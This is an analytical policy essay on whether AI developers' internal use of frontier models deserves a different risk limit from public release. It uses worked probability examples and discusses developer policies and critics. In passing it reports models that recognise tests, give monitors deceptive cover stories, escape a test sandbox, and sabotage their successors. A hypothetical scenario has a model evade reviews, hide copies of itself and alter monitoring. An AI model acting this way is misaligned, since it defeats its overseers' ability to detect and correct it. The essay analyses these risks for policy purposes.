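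There is some evidence that monitoring can improve detection of misbehaviour in ordinary internal use. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but replaying known problems cannot show how well the safeguards would detect a new kind of misbehaviour, especially one that a model was trying to hide.

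OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter rules that followed the incident. The company now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps took the full time, agents could continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A developer can accept the extra computing and delays in its own research, but would find it harder to impose them on every customer.

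### How the ranking can reverse

Either internal use or public release can be the more dangerous setting. The table shows invented yearly probabilities of a catastrophe of the same severity, starting with the misuse figures from the earlier example. It leaves out possession risk, which exists in both settings. Because the probabilities are so small, adding them across pathways gives almost exactly the chance that at least one pathway leads to a catastrophe.

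| Setting and pathway | Starting case | Changed case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Internal use: insider misuse | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Internal use: misalignment | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |
| **Internal use: total** | **0.0004** | **0.0010** |
| Public release: outsider misuse | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Public release: misalignment | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| **Public release: total** | **0.0006** | **0.0002** |

In the starting case, public release is one and a half times as risky as internal use. The developer then improves its public safeguards, which cuts each malicious outsider's chance of success from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000. Meanwhile, it lets its models do much more of its AI research, with wider access and less human review, and the risk from misalignment inside the company triples. Internal use is now five times as risky as public release.

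Either change alone would have reversed the ranking. With the other starting figures fixed, internal use becomes the riskier setting if outsider misuse falls below 0.0003 or internal misalignment rises above 0.0005. An error of less than a factor of two in either estimate could therefore make the ranking wrong, and real estimates of these risks are probably much less accurate than that.

If both settings had the same risk limit throughout, say 0.0005 a year, the developer would have to make public release safer at first and internal use safer later.

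A company that releases a model normally keeps using it internally, so the two risks add up. In this example, the risk from public release falls by two-thirds over the year, but the combined risk rises by a fifth, from 0.0010 to 0.0012. If the company reported only on its public product, it would appear to have become much safer.

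## Arguments for tolerating more risk in internal use

An argument for tolerating more risk in internal use has to hold even when the estimated risk after safeguards is the same as for public release. The four arguments below concern how trustworthy employees are, what a developer learns from its own model, how easily it can stop, and how valuable safety research is when rivals are pressing ahead. Most of the people quoted made these points to support something else, such as lighter safeguards, so the conclusions here go further than theirs.

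### Few, trusted users

1. Internal use gives a model to a few people, whom the developer has vetted and can monitor.
2. These people are less likely than the public to cause a catastrophe with it.
3. Society should tolerate more risk where misuse is less likely.

Therefore, society should tolerate more risk from internal use than from public release.

Anthropic has at least twice used the small number of its employees to justify revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, it changed the deployment standard for its more dangerous models so that internal use and use by sufficiently trusted outsiders required only access controls and monitoring, while products open to everyone still had to pass intensive adversarial testing. In May 2025, it stopped requiring the security standard for those models to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat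 depended on large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, so the few employees who might be able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk.

Both changes concerned safeguards, which a developer can relax for a small group of users without changing its risk limit. Having fewer users can lower the risk, but it doesn't justify a higher limit. If internal use and public release carry the same estimated total risk, the small number of internal users is not reassuring, because each of them poses more risk on average. For a company with 5,000 employees and 100 million public users, a total risk of 1 in 10,000 from each group averages 1 in 50 million per employee and 1 in a trillion per public user, a 20,000-fold difference.

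A defender could reply that a company knows its staff much better than its customers, so its estimate of internal misuse is more reliable. That may be so, but a limit applied to a cautious upper bound on risk already accounts for how reliable the estimate is. Trust in employees can therefore justify lighter safeguards against misuse, but not a higher tolerance for risk. A company also learns nothing about the model by vetting employees. In its note on the May 2025 change, Anthropic acknowledged that the main threat from models that automate AI research was sabotage by the models. For its most capable class of models, the company now recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use them to greatly increase their chances of causing a catastrophe.

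### Learning from internal use

1. Some faults in a model appear only when people use it for real work.
2. A developer that finds these faults internally can fix them before the public encounters them.
3. Protecting the public is a benefit to society, and society can reasonably accept more risk in exchange for a larger benefit.

Therefore, society should tolerate more risk from internal use than from public release.

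Unlike the number of users, this benefit could matter even when the estimated risks are equal. Amodei comes close to this argument in his September 2026 essay, where he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he concludes that developers should slow down and use the time to study their models. He does not say they should learn by giving the models wide access to the company.

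Developers may be able to do much of this learning in restricted tests. A developer can find out whether a model will help design a weapon by asking it in a closed environment. The developer can also see whether an agent cheats when it gets stuck by giving it hard programming tasks in a copy of the company's code, with no internet access and no permission to change the original. Other faults are harder to find this way. Agents that work together for weeks may develop habits that would not appear in a two-day test, and employees may gradually stop checking work they have come to trust.

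Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves well only in tests, a developer might have to watch it at work to see how it behaves otherwise. But the model may also detect that the company is monitoring its work. Mills's sources described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a deceptive "cover story". A developer could give such a model access to its real systems and still learn little about how the model behaves when unmonitored.

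When full internal use reveals more than restricted testing, the extra lessons justify the extra risk only if they prevent more risk than they create. Suppose restricted testing would find eight of a model's ten serious faults, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, and full internal use would find all ten, with a 10 in 100,000 chance. Finding the last two faults therefore adds a risk of 9 in 100,000. If each fault would have caused a catastrophe after release with probability 3 in 100,000, finding both prevents a risk of only 6 in 100,000, and the developer should stay with restricted testing. If that probability were 5 in 100,000, finding both would prevent a risk of 10 in 100,000, and full internal use would be slightly better. Real developers can't count the faults they have yet to find, but the same comparison applies.

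Restricted testing is not always safe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to isolate them, and an internal company assistant with good monitoring might have been less dangerous than that test. The developer has to compare the actual restrictions and monitoring in each case.

Developers can also choose an option between a closed test and full internal use, which lets them keep learning about a model without immediately giving it every privilege. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The case for accepting extra risk is weaker for a model that its developer never plans to release,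 such as Anthropic's Model 2, because its faults would never reach the public directly. The lessons from using it could still help make its successors safer.

### Reversibility

1. A developer can stop its own use of a model at once.
2. It cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.
3. When two activities carry the same estimated risk, society can reasonably accept more from the one that the developer can stop if the estimate proves too low.

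Therefore, society should tolerate more risk from internal use than from the release of weights.

Being able to stop using a model can greatly reduce the total risk if the developer has underestimated how dangerous it is. Suppose a developer estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 per month, whether it keeps the model internal or releases the weights. The true figure is 1 in 10,000 in both cases, and the developer discovers the mistake after a month. If only its employees have the model, it can stop using it after running a total risk of 1 in 10,000. If people have downloaded the weights and go on using them for two years, the total is about 24 in 10,000.

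This calculation assumes that the developer discovers its mistake. If the main danger is that the model secretly sabotages the training of its successor, the developer may see no incident that reveals the estimate was too low. It could then use the model for the full two years and run the same total risk as with the downloaded weights. Anthropic's policy likewise says that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. Being able to switch a model off therefore helps only if monitoring alerts the developer to the problem in time.

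A defender could reply that a developer can prepare for late discovery. It can keep old copies of its code and models, record every change an agent makes, and rebuild a successor from a version that predates the sabotage. These measures would make internal use more reversible than the objector assumes. But they only help if someone notices the sabotage before the successor has done serious harm. The developer also needs records that the model could not alter.

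The argument is much weaker when the public can use the model only through an interface. In the example above, a developer that closed the interface after a month would also have run a risk of 1 in 10,000. Closing it might take longer in practice, because customers would complain and some would have built their own products on the model. If this delayed the closure by another month, the total risk would be 2 in 10,000, still far below the figure for downloaded weights.

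Stopping internal use can be slow too. A company whose agents do several days of work for every day of human work would disrupt most of its research by switching them off, so managers might want strong evidence first. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would stop internal use faster than it would close a public product.

Reversibility also matters less when the released weights add little to what is already available, because recalling one more copy of an equivalent model would change little. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that a model which only reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities creates minimal extra risk, and therefore recommends comparing each open-weight model with existing tools. It would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. The reversibility argument is strongest for weights that are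 more capable than anything the public can already download.

### Safety benefits and competition

1. A developer's best internal models speed up its safety research and its defensive work, such as finding software flaws before attackers do.
2. If a careful developer holds back, less careful ones may overtake it, and the world would lose some of this work.
3. This could increase society's total risk by more than the careful developer's restraint reduced it.
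4. Internal use provides more of these benefits than public release does.

Therefore, society should tolerate more risk from a careful developer's internal use than from its public releases.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers.

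Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because of the competitive part of the argument. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whether or not other developers did the same. Version 3 describes reducing risk as a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused to add safeguards while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

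Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed the change for GovAI, point out that this reverses the default for future safeguards. Previously, Anthropic planned strong safeguards but could weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it plans weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. The change did not lower the safeguards already in place.

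Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real. They worry mainly that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments or competitors to act. They are less troubled than other critics because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the old policy had an escape clause. If the company had kept the commitment and then used the clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They conclude that it is better to be honest about the constraints, but that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation.

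This reasoning applies to training and public release as well as internal use, so it doesn't by itself justify a higher limit for internal use. That depends on whether internal use provides more of the safety benefits. This is plausible for alignment research, which the developer's own staff can do with an unreleased model. It is less plausible for cyber defence, because a bank or hospital may need access to the model to find flaws in its own software. A limited release could give them that access without releasing the model to everyone. Public products also help fund safety research and let outsiders study the models.

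#### Five developers and a rising total

A developer that relies on this argument will probably want to count only its marginal risk, because it does not control what its competitors do. But if every developer counts only marginal risk, total risk can rise without any developer exceeding a limit.

Suppose a rule lets each of five developers add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of catastrophe, and society would accept 0.2% from the whole industry. If all five add the full amount, they obey the rule but raise the probability from zero to about 0.5%, two and a half times what society would accept. Each can correctly say that about four-fifths of the danger would exist even if it had added none. To stay within 0.2%, the five would have to share a risk budget that gave each of them about 0.04 percentage points.

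The problem grows if the rule treats existing models as the new baseline, and it grows faster if the rule allows each developer to raise the existing risk by a percentage. Five successive increases of 10% would raise the total by 61%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk, and describes comparing each open-weight release with the previous one as a "slippery slope".

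Developers might also count the risks they expect their competitors to create in future. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. In the five-developer example, each developer might reason that if it stopped, a competitor would build an equivalent model, so its own marginal risk was close to zero. All five could report a marginal risk of nearly zero while the world faced a 0.5% chance of catastrophe every year.

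A defender of Anthropic's reasoning could accept all this and still deny that one developer should stop alone. Stopping would cut the total risk from 0.5% to 0.4% only if the other four developers did not change their behavior. They might hire its researchers, win its customers and take more risks, and the loss of the careful developer's safety research could increase the risk further. If the risk from each of the four rose above 0.125%, the total would be higher than before. If it rose only to 0.11%, the total would be 0.44%, and stopping would still have helped.

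The argument therefore depends on how competitors would respond, and the critics expect a different response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that when Anthropic races to build more powerful AI, it encourages others to race, and also to copy its safety practices. If so, the other four might slow down when it did. Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He acknowledges that being ahead makes Anthropic more influential but also accelerates the field, and he rejects the idea that the company should simply rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

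Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes a more direct challenge on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, it would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The group also doubts that developers will be able to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI speeding up safety research. If the group is right, the safety benefits of internal use may arrive too late to compensate for the risk.

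No one has good evidence about how four competitors would react if a fifth developer paused. Developers also have a financial interest in concluding that they should continue, and several employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. As a partial check, Anthropic's policy requires the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to approve the risk report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed. This makes the decision harder to hide within the company but does not limit the total risk from the industry.

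### Which arguments survive

Having fewer, more trusted users is no reason to tolerate more risk from any model. The chance to learn from internal use can justify some extra risk for a model that the developer intends to release, but only for work that a restricted test could not reproduce. A developer might reasonably let such a model write software for an internal tool, with people reviewing the results. Letting the model edit the code that trains its successor would be much harder to justify, because a fault there could spread before anyone learned from it.

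Reversibility is a good reason to tolerate more risk from internal use than from releasing the weights of an unusually capable model, but little reason to tolerate more than from a product that the developer can withdraw. How reversible internal use is also depends on the task. A developer can stop an agent that is searching an isolated copy of some software for flaws and discard the results, but it may be unable to undo months of unnoticed changes to its training data.

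Safety benefits could justify a higher tolerance for alignment research and defensive work, but only if less careful rivals are close behind the developer and the work would not get done if the developer held back. The competitive argument mostly stops applying when the developer is well ahead, and Anthropic's policy reflects this. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

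The safety benefits also do not extend to using a model to make the next one more capable, although the same model can do both safety and capabilities research. Anthropic has begun an experiment in which, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. Safety research can begin immediately. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said the waiting period could grow over time. He has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days at first.

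Critics think 14 days is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland projects that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. The boundary between safety and capability research may also be hard to enforce, because a better tool for finding errors in training code helps both.

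## Arguments for tolerating less risk in internal use

People who worry about internal use usually ask for more oversight of it rather than a lower risk limit. For example, Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A developer could extend its safeguards in this way and still apply the same risk limit to both. An argument for a different internal limit, whether lower or higher, has to hold even when internal use and public release have the same estimated risk.

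### Consent and benefit

1. A catastrophe caused by internal use would mainly harm people outside the company.
2. Those people do not use the model and may not know that it exists, so they neither share its benefits nor consent to its risks.
3. Society should tolerate less risk when the people who bear it have not agreed to it and gain nothing from it.

Therefore, society should tolerate less risk from internal use than from public release.

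METR objects to companies developing models in secret and announcing them only on release, because this endangers the public without its knowledge or consent. Employees, by contrast, know about the model, are paid to work with it and can resign. Regulators of other hazards often let informed workers bear more risk than the public.

However, developers do not get everyone's consent for a public release either. If 100 million people use a model, about 99% of the world's population does not, and an engineered epidemic would kill users and non-users alike. Even the users have hardly agreed to that risk by accepting a chatbot's terms of service. The lack of individual consent is therefore a reason to set a low limit on risk for both internal use and public release.

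A defender could reply that knowledge matters even without consent. People who know about a model can object to it, vote for politicians who would restrict it, or prepare for its effects. METR gives the example of image generators without their usual restrictions, which can make extremely realistic pictures of any scene. People who know such a tool exists can be suspicious of the pictures they see, while people who don't know may believe them.

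But a company can tell people about a model without releasing it. Outsiders know about Anthropic's Model 2, for instance, although they can't use it. Anthropic's policy also commits the company to providing an analysis of an internal model within 30 days if it determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those of any model it has already analysed in public. A model can do a lot of work in 30 days, and telling people about a risk does not mean asking whether they accept it. Still, the knowledge argument supports a lower tolerance only for secret internal use.

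The second premise also understates what outsiders gain. An internal model might find software flaws whose repair protects everyone, or help to develop a medicine. But the developer decides whether to share these benefits, whereas customers of a public model benefit from it directly. If a company uses a model mainly to get ahead of its competitors, outsiders bear nearly all the risk and may gain almost nothing. That unfair distribution is a reason for a lower risk limit even if everyone knows about the model.

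### Lasting effects

1. Developers use internal models to help build later models.
2. A misaligned model could sabotage its successors, so one failure could affect every later model.
3. Society should tolerate less risk of harm that spreads and lasts in this way.

Therefore, society should tolerate less risk from internal use than from public release.

Anthropic's policy has a category for this danger, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive people. A model belongs in the category if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to models that major AI companies use extensively themselves. Those models could manipulate the training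 and deployment of their successors, and the evidence the company uses to judge whether those successors are safe. For example, a model that writes the safety tests for its successor could make a dangerous successor look harmless.

Stix and colleagues describe how an ordinary instruction could lead to sabotage. A company tells a model to improve its AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more resources and freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow its work, and it learns to get around them because training rewards faster results. Eventually it seeks power and avoids oversight even when neither helps the research. It might hide copies of itself, alter the monitoring, or sabotage safety research that could expose it. By the time anyone noticed, millions of copies might be working across the company and its partners.

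Faster research would also leave less time to notice problems in each model. Stix and colleagues assume that AI algorithms currently become three times as efficient each year, and imagine an internal model that raises this to nine times. The company would then make what is now a year's progress in six months, because a ninefold gain each year is a threefold gain every six months. If each new model still represented the same amount of progress, the company would have half as long to check it before using it to build the next one.

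The scenario is hypothetical, and it assumes that researchers have not solved misalignment and that the company's oversight is poor. Even if it is possible, a critic could object that it only describes a very severe harm, which a limit based on severity already covers. Suppose an internal model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of sabotaging its successor, and the sabotage would raise the probability of a later global catastrophe by 5 percentage points. Each year of internal use then adds 1 in 20,000 to the probability of a global catastrophe. The developer should compare that figure with its limit for global catastrophes, which should already be much stricter than its limit for smaller harms. If the developer lowered the limit again because the effects would be lasting, it would be counting the same fact twice.

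This objection mostly succeeds if the limit includes delayed harms. A limit on deaths within 12 months would miss sabotage that led to a catastrophe three years later. One solution is to limit the chance of sabotage directly. With the numbers above, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the later catastrophe would allow at most a 1 in 500 chance of sabotage.

Severity does not measure how well society can correct its mistakes afterwards. After an epidemic, the survivors can investigate what went wrong and change the rules, but successful sabotage might corrupt the tests and monitoring that people would need to discover their mistake. If two activities would cause the same number of deaths with the same probability, society has a reason to prefer the one that leaves it better able to correct itself. This is the reversibility argument again, but here it favours a lower limit for internal use.

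That reason supports a stricter risk limit for using a model to build its successors, whoever owns the model, rather than for all internal use. Employees who use the same model to translate documents create little risk of this kind. A public model could also create the risk if other AI companies relied on it to write their training code.

### Lack of outside correction

1. When the public uses a model, many independent people can find its faults and press the developer to fix them.
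2. Outsiders cannot examine a model that only its developer uses.
3. Dangerous faults are more likely to persist when fewer people can find them and demand repairs.

Therefore, society should tolerate less risk from internal use than from public release.

Kwon and Casper note that regulators can learn about a public model from user reports, outside research, the media and competitors, regardless of what the company discloses. Companies often make improvements once a problem becomes visible. Internal use produces no such signals, so regulators need information to begin overseeing a model but can't demand it until they have oversight. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives.

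Suppose a fault appears in one of every million conversations. If employees have 20,000 conversations a day with the model, the fault will appear about once every 50 days, and whoever sees it may dismiss it as a fluke. If the public has 100 million conversations a day, it will appear about 100 times a day, and users will soon compare examples online.

Patel (2026) proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* using public release as a check on internal use. Patel would add a condition to Amodei's proposed waiting period, so that a developer could use a new model to help build its successor only after the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel thinks this rule would be extremely valuable for improving alignment if the whole industry had to follow it. The AI Futures Project has also argued against delaying release.

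But ordinary users are unlikely to find the faults that matter most for internal use. A model that misbehaves only when it can edit its developer's training code may never misbehave in a public chat. Public use is also a dangerous way to discover that a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Under Patel's rule, a developer with such a model would have to either release it or give up using it to build a successor.

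Another objection is that having few observers only makes the risk estimate less reliable, and a cautious upper bound already allows for that. The reply is that observers also put pressure on the developer. If only the company can examine a model, the same managers learn about a problem, decide how serious it is, and choose whether to tell anyone. A cautious original estimate does not ensure that they will act on what they learn later.

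Employees who speak publicly provide some outside correction. Mills's sources, for example, warned that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. But a journalist can't test the model, and employees may hesitate to risk their jobs. This argument therefore supports a lower risk limit when outsiders can't access an internal model, but it is much weaker if outside experts can examine the model and publish what they find.

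### Self-interest

1. A developer gains from using its model internally and also estimates the risk of doing so.
2. People who gain from an activity tend to underestimate its risks, even when they are honest.
3. A lower limit would compensate for estimates that are too low.

Therefore, society should tolerate less risk from internal use than from public release.

Under Anthropic's procedure, much of the judgment about a model's risk can stay inside the company. Its experts draft the risk report, and employees comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The policy requires an outside review only if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified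 degree and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request an outside review, and the company says it is working towards making such reviews routine.

Developers' self-interest in low risk estimates is a reason to tolerate less risk in internal use only when combined with the lack of outside correction. Developers profit from public releases too, often more directly, and a sales team waiting for a new product may press for a low estimate as hard as a research team does. After a public release, however, outsiders who have the model can challenge the estimate, and customers may leave if it proves badly wrong.

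Even where the estimates are biased, a lower limit may not be the best remedy. Suppose society's limit is 1 in 10,000 per year. A developer estimates its model's risk at 1 in 20,000, but the true figure is 1 in 2,000, so the model passes when it should fail. A regulator could compensate for the tenfold error by lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000. The model would then fail, but so would a model from a more careful developer that had correctly estimated its risk at 1 in 50,000. A model from a third developer could still pass with a true risk of 1 in 2,000 if that developer underestimated the risk by a factor of 100 and reported 1 in 200,000.

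An independent reviewer could correct each estimate and leave the limit at 1 in 10,000. The first and third developers would then fail, and the careful one would pass. A lower limit also does not make anyone look harder for evidence, and it might encourage a company to understate its risk even further.

Reviewers may lack the necessary access or expertise, or depend on the company for money. Under its rules, Anthropic excludes reviewing organisations with a financial interest in the company, and anyone working on the review who has a financial interest or close personal relationships there. It also gives reviewers nearly unredacted reports and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company calls the arrangement an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for this kind of review.

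In a national American poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Independent standards are not quite the same as independent reviewers, but both would take some of the judgment away from the companies.

Where an independent reviewer is available, review is therefore a better remedy than a lower risk limit. Otherwise, a lower limit can serve as a crude substitute, and it should apply to any risk estimate that nobody independent has checked. That would include an estimate made the day before a public release, when outsiders have not yet been able to test the model.

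### Concentrated power

1. Internal use can give a few people capabilities that nobody else has or knows about.
2. They could use these capabilities to gain power that courts, voters and competitors cannot check.
3. Society should tolerate less risk from an activity that could concentrate power in this way.

Therefore, society should tolerate less risk from internal use than from public release.

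A coup has traditionally required many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or warn the authorities. Stix and colleagues worry that AI could replace most of these people. In one of their scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They begin with legitimate work, but gradually use the model to pursue their own aims. It could help them manipulate the public, break into automated military systems, or build hidden loyalties into AI that the government relies on. Outsiders might get no warning, because a company can greatly improve its models through better software, without buying the extra hardware that would attract attention.

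Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. Governments might come to depend on a company's internal models for advice and defence, which would give influence to whoever controls the models. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes one expert who thinks centralised power may be the most persistent risk. The companies that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it, and technical measures alone can't easily reverse the resulting advantage.

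Public release is a poor remedy for the concentration of power if the capability is dangerous. A company should not give 50 million people a model that can design biological weapons just because 50 people already have it. Public release might also fail to reduce the concentration of power, since the company could keep a more capable model for itself.

A defender can answer that more people should share control of such a model than have access to it. The company could tell legislators and regulators what the model can do, require several people to approve sensitive uses, and keep records that executives cannot delete. Anthropic also suggests an internal usage policy that even the chief executive could not easily bypass. With these measures, limiting the model to a few users would be much less worrying.

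Whether the argument also requires a lower limit depends on what counts as a catastrophe. California's definition might not cover a bloodless seizure of power, in which case even a very low limit based on that definition would not address the danger. If the definition included the overthrow of a government, the developer would already include that possibility in its estimate of catastrophic risk, and a lower limit would again count the danger twice.

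People can reasonably object to being at the mercy of a small group, whether or not it ever abuses its position. They lose their independence as soon as the group gains that power, so the loss is a definite harm of internal use rather than a small probability of catastrophe. It reduces the net benefit of internal use, and therefore how much risk society should accept in exchange.

### A secret model and a public one

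Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people within a year. In one case, 50 employees use the model and nobody else knows it exists. In the other, 50 million people use it and everyone knows about the model and its risk. The total benefit is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths, which is 100. A limit based only on probability and severity would therefore treat the two cases alike.

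Individual consent barely distinguishes the public case from the secret one. The 50 million users are about 0.6% of the world's population, so if the epidemic killed people at random, users would account for only about 0.6 of the 100 expected deaths in the public case. Employees would account for practically none in the secret case. Even if every user had freely accepted the risk, more than 99% of the expected victims in the public case would not have.

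The other arguments depend partly on whether the 1 in 10,000 figure is certain or only the developer's estimate. The table shows which of them give a reason to prefer the public case.

| Consideration | Probability is certain | Probability is the developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Barely | Barely |
| Public knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing of benefits | If employees keep them | If employees keep them |
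| Lasting effects | No | Only if they are missing from the estimate |
| Outside correction | No | Yes |
| Self-interest | No | Yes, if outsiders check only the public model |
| Concentrated power | Yes, if the model gives the employees power | Yes, if the model gives the employees power |

A $5 billion benefit could mean $100 million for each of 50 employees or $100 for each of 50 million users. Most people would find the second distribution fairer. But if the employees were developing a vaccine that would help billions of people, secret internal use would spread the benefits more widely than public release.

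Public knowledge is the most disputed item. Someone who cares only about outcomes could say it has no value here, because the 1 in 10,000 estimate already includes any protection it gives people. Someone who cares about how decisions are made could answer that people are entitled to contest a serious risk to their lives, even if they would lose the argument. Better estimates cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the same probability.

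Secrecy accounts for much more of the difference than the number of users does. If the company announced the 50-person project, published the risk, and let an independent reviewer confirm the estimate, the only remaining differences would be any unfairness in the benefits and whatever power the model still gave the employees. Conversely, if a company released a model to 50 million people but concealed a dangerous capability, those people would know as little about the risk as the public does when the project is secret.

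None of the arguments determines how much lower the limit for the secret case should be. Someone who would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 from the public model could, without contradiction, choose 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a million for the secret one. It may be easier to agree on conditions than on a number. For example, a developer could be held to the stricter limit until it discloses the model and obtains an independent review.

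### What risk the public would accept

Since almost nobody at risk can consent individually, surveys may give some idea of what people would accept. The most relevant figures come from a survey of 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes the survey, and the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025.

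About half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk from AI in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Everyone could share these enormous benefits, so unfair distribution does not explain the refusal. However, someone who refused a 1% risk might accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the answers do not show the highest probability that people would tolerate.

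The survey also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and most would support even a 50-year delay. This suggests that people would give up a lot of progress for a tenfold reduction in risk, though it does not mean they would find the remaining 0.5% acceptable.

Finally, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, in which Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. This standard is hard to turn into a limit because an AI model has no equivalent of a flight, passengers choose to board, and few respondents can have had a calculation in mind. If it meant a 1 in 30 million chance of death per year for each of the world's 8 billion people, it would allow about 270 expected deaths a year. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that killed a million people would meet that standard, with 100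 expected deaths a year, but the same chance of one that killed 10 million would not, with 1,000.

Noetel paraphrases the questions, and their exact wording could greatly affect the answers. One person might take "catastrophic" to mean a thousand deaths and another, human extinction. People also find small probabilities hard to judge, and might answer differently if a question said "1 in 100" instead of "1%".

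Noetel reports no question that compares internal use with public release, so the results don't directly support a different limit for either. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, which suggests that many would object to risks that only the company had assessed. Researchers could test this by describing the same model, benefits and probability of a million deaths to every respondent, but telling half that the company was using the model in secret and the other half that it had released it to the public.

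## One limit for both, and how the two risks affect each other

Society could set the same maximum probability of a given harm for internal use and public release. A developer could still use lighter safeguards for its employees than for its customers, as long as each set of safeguards kept the risk below that maximum.

### The case for an equal limit

1. A risk limit exists to protect the people whom a catastrophe could harm.
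2. An epidemic is just as bad for its victims whether an internal model or a public one helped to cause it.
3. Facts that make one setting more dangerous, such as the number of users or the model's access, already raise its estimated risk.

Therefore, society should set the same limit for internal use and public release.

Some proposals come close to setting one limit for both internal use and public release. Amodei wants the government to be able to block public releases, internal training and internal use if they present "an unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over what counts as unacceptable. Because Amodei's proposal sets no numerical limit, an agency could still be stricter about internal use than public release, or the reverse.

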